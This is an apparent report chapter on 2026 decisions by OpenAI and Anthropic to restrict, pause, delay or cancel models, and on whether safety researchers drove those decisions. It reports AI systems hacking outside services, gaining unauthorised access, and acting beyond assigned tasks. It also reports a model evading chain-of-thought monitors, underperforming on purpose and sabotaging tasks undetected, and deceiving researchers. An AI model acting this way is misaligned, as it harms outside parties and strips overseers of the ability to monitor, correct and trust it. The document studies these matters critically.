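In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. This evidence gives Anthropic's stated reason some support, though calling a model too dangerous to release also helps to promote it.

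In June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

Under Anthropic's rules, the decision in April belonged to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company seems to have gone further than its voluntary policy required, since that policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its compliance framework does cover them, so the law could have been a factor, but SB 53 itself did not require Anthropic to keep the model from the public. There is also no public account of testers asking for the restriction and executives resisting it, and the leaders may have agreed with the testers from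 the start.

### The training pause of summer 2026

After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face and four other services in July 2026, the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August and was still holding some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

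Accounts differ on how much work OpenAI paused. Seetharaman wrote that the company had paused "much of its model development". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, described a pause in some aspects of training while other research and work on customer products continued. Forlini also reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns.

The July incident probably caused OpenAI's first stoppage, which came straight after it. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and pointed to evidence that Astra, an unreleased model with no part in the break-in, might be critically dangerous for cybersecurity. But OpenAI dates that finding to 7 August, after the first stoppage. The finding helps to explain why some work stayed on hold for longer.

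There is no public account of who first asked for the pause or whether anyone opposed it. OpenAI said in its July statement that it would take its findings to the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee after it finished investigating. Both bodies were therefore due to examine the incident after the first pause, as one would expect in an emergency.

The pause led to a new rule that gives staff more power than most of OpenAI's published procedures do. When the company's monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. They don't have to persuade an executive first, so the default for this narrow kind of decision has changed from continuing to stopping. That is close to step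 4 on the authority scale, where staff can block something unless executives overrule them.

The safety team shares this power with the researchers whose run is at stake, and OpenAI hasn't explained who can restart a run after a pause. The rule covers only alarms during training, so it doesn't help a tester who thinks a model is too dangerous to release. Still, the rule, which came from an accident, does change who can stop a training run.

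Safety research also gained some resources. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its new secure systems before other research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was giving more computing power to studying how its models reason and act. The Superalignment team had asked for computing power and reportedly failed to get it.

### Two findings about GPT-6 Astra

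On 7 August OpenAI told Axios that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and that it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. The Preparedness Framework required this for a model at the Critical level. On 1 September the company concluded that Astra had reached that level, and released it two days later.

The delay lasted at most 27 days from the first announcement, but its exact length is unknown because no planned release date is public. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations received the model first and that paying customers would follow within days. OpenAI restricted the most powerful cybersecurity features to a small group of trusted testers.

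The model may have changed during the delay, and OpenAI at least had better evidence about it by the end. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the July incident, with the usual safeguards switched off, Sol tried to attack off-limits systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also introduced a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which a model has to pass before employees can use it internally.

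OpenAI also released Astra despite finding that it was harder to monitor than Sol, which its *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed on launch day. Monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. Astra could control that reasoning better and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI replied that these results came mostly from tests where it had told Astra to hide, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall.

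That defence is reasonable, and a company that only wanted good publicity could have left the finding out of its summary. But the two findings had very different effects. The hacking finding corresponded to a published threshold with consequences attached, while the framework apparently had no threshold for how easily people can monitor a model. A researcher worried about monitoring would have had to win the argument on its merits days before a major launch, and nobody outside the company knows whether anyone tried.

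### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned an October launch. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks in internal testing. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

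This is the best evidence for the influence of safety researchers. OpenAI cancelled the model because of how it tended to behave, which is what alignment researchers study. The company's public explanation cited its own standards and did not mention a legal duty or a Critical rating.

OpenAI also had fairly little to lose by giving up GPT-6.1. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, so its customers already had something new. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. GPT-6.1's main selling point was that it would handle more work without human help. Businesses would be reluctant to buy such a model when it opened apps without permission, so the sales staff may have had little reason to fight for it.

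### Counting the triggers

The table includes one case from the lobbying section, the export controls that the Commerce Department placed on Anthropic in June 2026, because leaving it out would understate the government's importance.

| Case | Who raised the concern | Who decided | What happened | Main trigger | Legal requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India, by 2023 | Unclear; directors learned of it later | Microsoft ran the test | In use before the safety board's review | No restraint | None |
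| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Murati | Unclear | Went through the board after she checked with Kwon | An executive's check | None |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Testers, anonymously | OpenAI's leaders | Released after about a week of severe-risk tests | No restraint | None |
| ChatGPT's adult mode, March 2026 | A policy executive, advisers, staff and investors | OpenAI's leaders | Shelved indefinitely | Objections | None known |
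| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Unclear | Anthropic's leaders | Restricted to selected organisations | Test results | None known |
| Anthropic's models under export controls, June 2026 | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Offline until Anthropic added safeguards | Government order | Yes |
| OpenAI's training pause, July to August 2026 | Unclear | OpenAI's leaders | Two-week pause; largest run held until 28 August | Incident | None known |
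| GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | Testers | OpenAI's leaders | Delayed, then released with more safeguards | Test results | None known; the company's own framework required it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Testers | OpenAI's leaders | Cancelled | Test results | None known |

In seven of the nine cases, somebody restrained a model or feature, or kept a review in place. Test results were the main trigger in three of the seven. The main triggers in the other four were an incident, a government order, an executive's check and a set of objections. Counting the errors in ChatGPT's age checks as a test result would raise the number of cases triggered mainly by test results to four.

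There are too few cases to give percentages, and the cases aren't independent. The evidence about Astra, for instance, contributed to both the long hold on the largest training run and the delay of the release. The count also can't measure how much each cause mattered, because a bad test result may lead to a delay only when politicians are watching.

None of the nine is a documented case of safety researchers blocking a release that executives wanted. In the cases that depended on test results, the leaders appear to have accepted the researchers' evidence, which shows that the researchers had influence and may be how a healthy company works. But authority can be observed only when people disagree, and Murati, the one person on record as successfully resisting the chief executive, was a senior executive herself.

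### How much regulation contributed

The export controls are the clearest example of government restraining a model, and they took effect without any safety researcher at Anthropic having to win an argument. The general laws on AI safety had a less visible effect. In its three posts about Astra and the pause, published between 18 August and 3 September, OpenAI repeatedly cited its Preparedness Framework and didn't mention any law.

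This silence isn't conclusive, because companies have reasons not to publicize their legal risks. A lawyer at OpenAI could have argued for stopping by citing the company's published framework under SB 53 or the EU Code's rule on acceptable risk, especially as the European Commission's power to fine providers began that August. She could also have cited laws against computer intrusion, which have nothing to do with AI policy.

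The same laws applied to Anthropic, whose models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, after the company accidentally gave them an internet connection. Yet Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in a report that August that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards it described. If SB 53 or the EU Code had required a pause after such incidents, we would expect both companies to have paused.

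The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's incident was worse and its framework contained a promise about Critical models, whereas Anthropic had in February dropped its general promise to pause. But both differences suggest that incidents and company rules led to OpenAI's decision, since the two companies were subject to the same law.

OpenAI was under heavy political pressure that August. The employees' open letter had come out only weeks earlier, and Hugging Face's chief executive was calling for mandatory disclosure of such hacks. The Trump administration was designing a voluntary process for reviewing models before release and had briefed companies on it the same week OpenAI announced Astra's delay. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans. OpenAI had good reason to look responsible before officials settled the details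 of the review process.

This pressure probably explains the publicity better than it explains the first stoppage. OpenAI had just discovered that it couldn't contain the models, so it had to stop running them in unsafe conditions regardless of pressure from Washington. But it chose to brief reporters on its "pacing", a word that echoed the employees' letter, and to ask California three days later to strengthen SB 53. The political pressure may also have made the pause longer or stricter, but there is no good way to check.

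OpenAI had commercial reasons both for and against pausing. Pausing delayed research and added computing costs, and experts told Forlini that the computing power used to investigate the hack alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million. But OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a second break-in before the listing could have cost far more. Anthropic was also preparing for a listing and reached the opposite decision, so a planned listing can't by itself explain OpenAI's choice.

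Of the possible causes of the pause, the leaders' own views are the hardest to test. Altman said that OpenAI had always promised to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", and told another interviewer that its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said he wanted to be "extremely confident" about the range of the models' abilities before training more capable ones. Both men may well have been sincere. Toner, who had voted to fire Altman in 2023, called the pause a positive sign.

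Researchers may also have had leverage that doesn't appear in any framework, because they could leave. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. The company had recently lost Heidecke and Achiam, as well as Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Freedman is an outsider giving an opinion, but if he is right, the researchers' power came from their ability to find another job, and it could shrink if rival companies stopped competing for them.

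### The cases that never become public

Seven of the nine cases come from OpenAI and the other two from Anthropic, so they can't show how Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI settle such disputes. Meta has reported behaviour similar to the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), and must have had to decide whether to keep testing. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to say that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, but she called this a "speculative opinion".

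OpenAI's disputes are better known than its competitors' partly because Musk had the money and motive to sue, and a trial produces sworn testimony that no journalist could obtain. A similar lawsuit against another company might reveal similar disputes, so OpenAI's prominence in the table doesn't mean that it overrules its researchers more often than its competitors do.

How the cases became public also varied with their outcome. The two in which a model went ahead without full testing are known from testimony, a book and anonymous employees. The companies themselves announced the restriction of Mythos Preview, the training pause and Astra's delay, and OpenAI confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 after a newspaper reported it. Company announcements alone would therefore suggest that companies usually choose caution.

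Public accounts also miss delays that safety researchers win privately. If a tester tells her manager that a model isn't ready, and the manager postpones the launch by two weeks before any date has been announced, nobody reports a delay. This may be the most common way for safety researchers to affect a release, and leaving it out would make their influence look smaller than it is. Cases in which the manager hears the same warning and launches on time also go unreported. Outsiders can't tell which happens more often, so the public cases can show that an outcome is possible but not how frequent it is.

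A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 may make it even harder to see when safety staff are quietly overruled. At the start of October it emerged that the company had fired three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

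OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It didn't publish the details. Korbak said the company told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email, but that the company had given her this access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked. Balesni believed all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

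In a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra to the press. They urged the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models, which had declined with Astra, and to keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company. They also wrote that the firings had left current employees "afraid to speak".

The public evidence isn't enough to decide between the two accounts. A company can legitimately fire someone for mishandling confidential material, even if that person also raises safety concerns. But employees who don't know why someone was fired can't judge whether it was justified, and a cautious tester might say less to outside auditors as a result. If she then loses an argument about a release, fewer people will hear about it.
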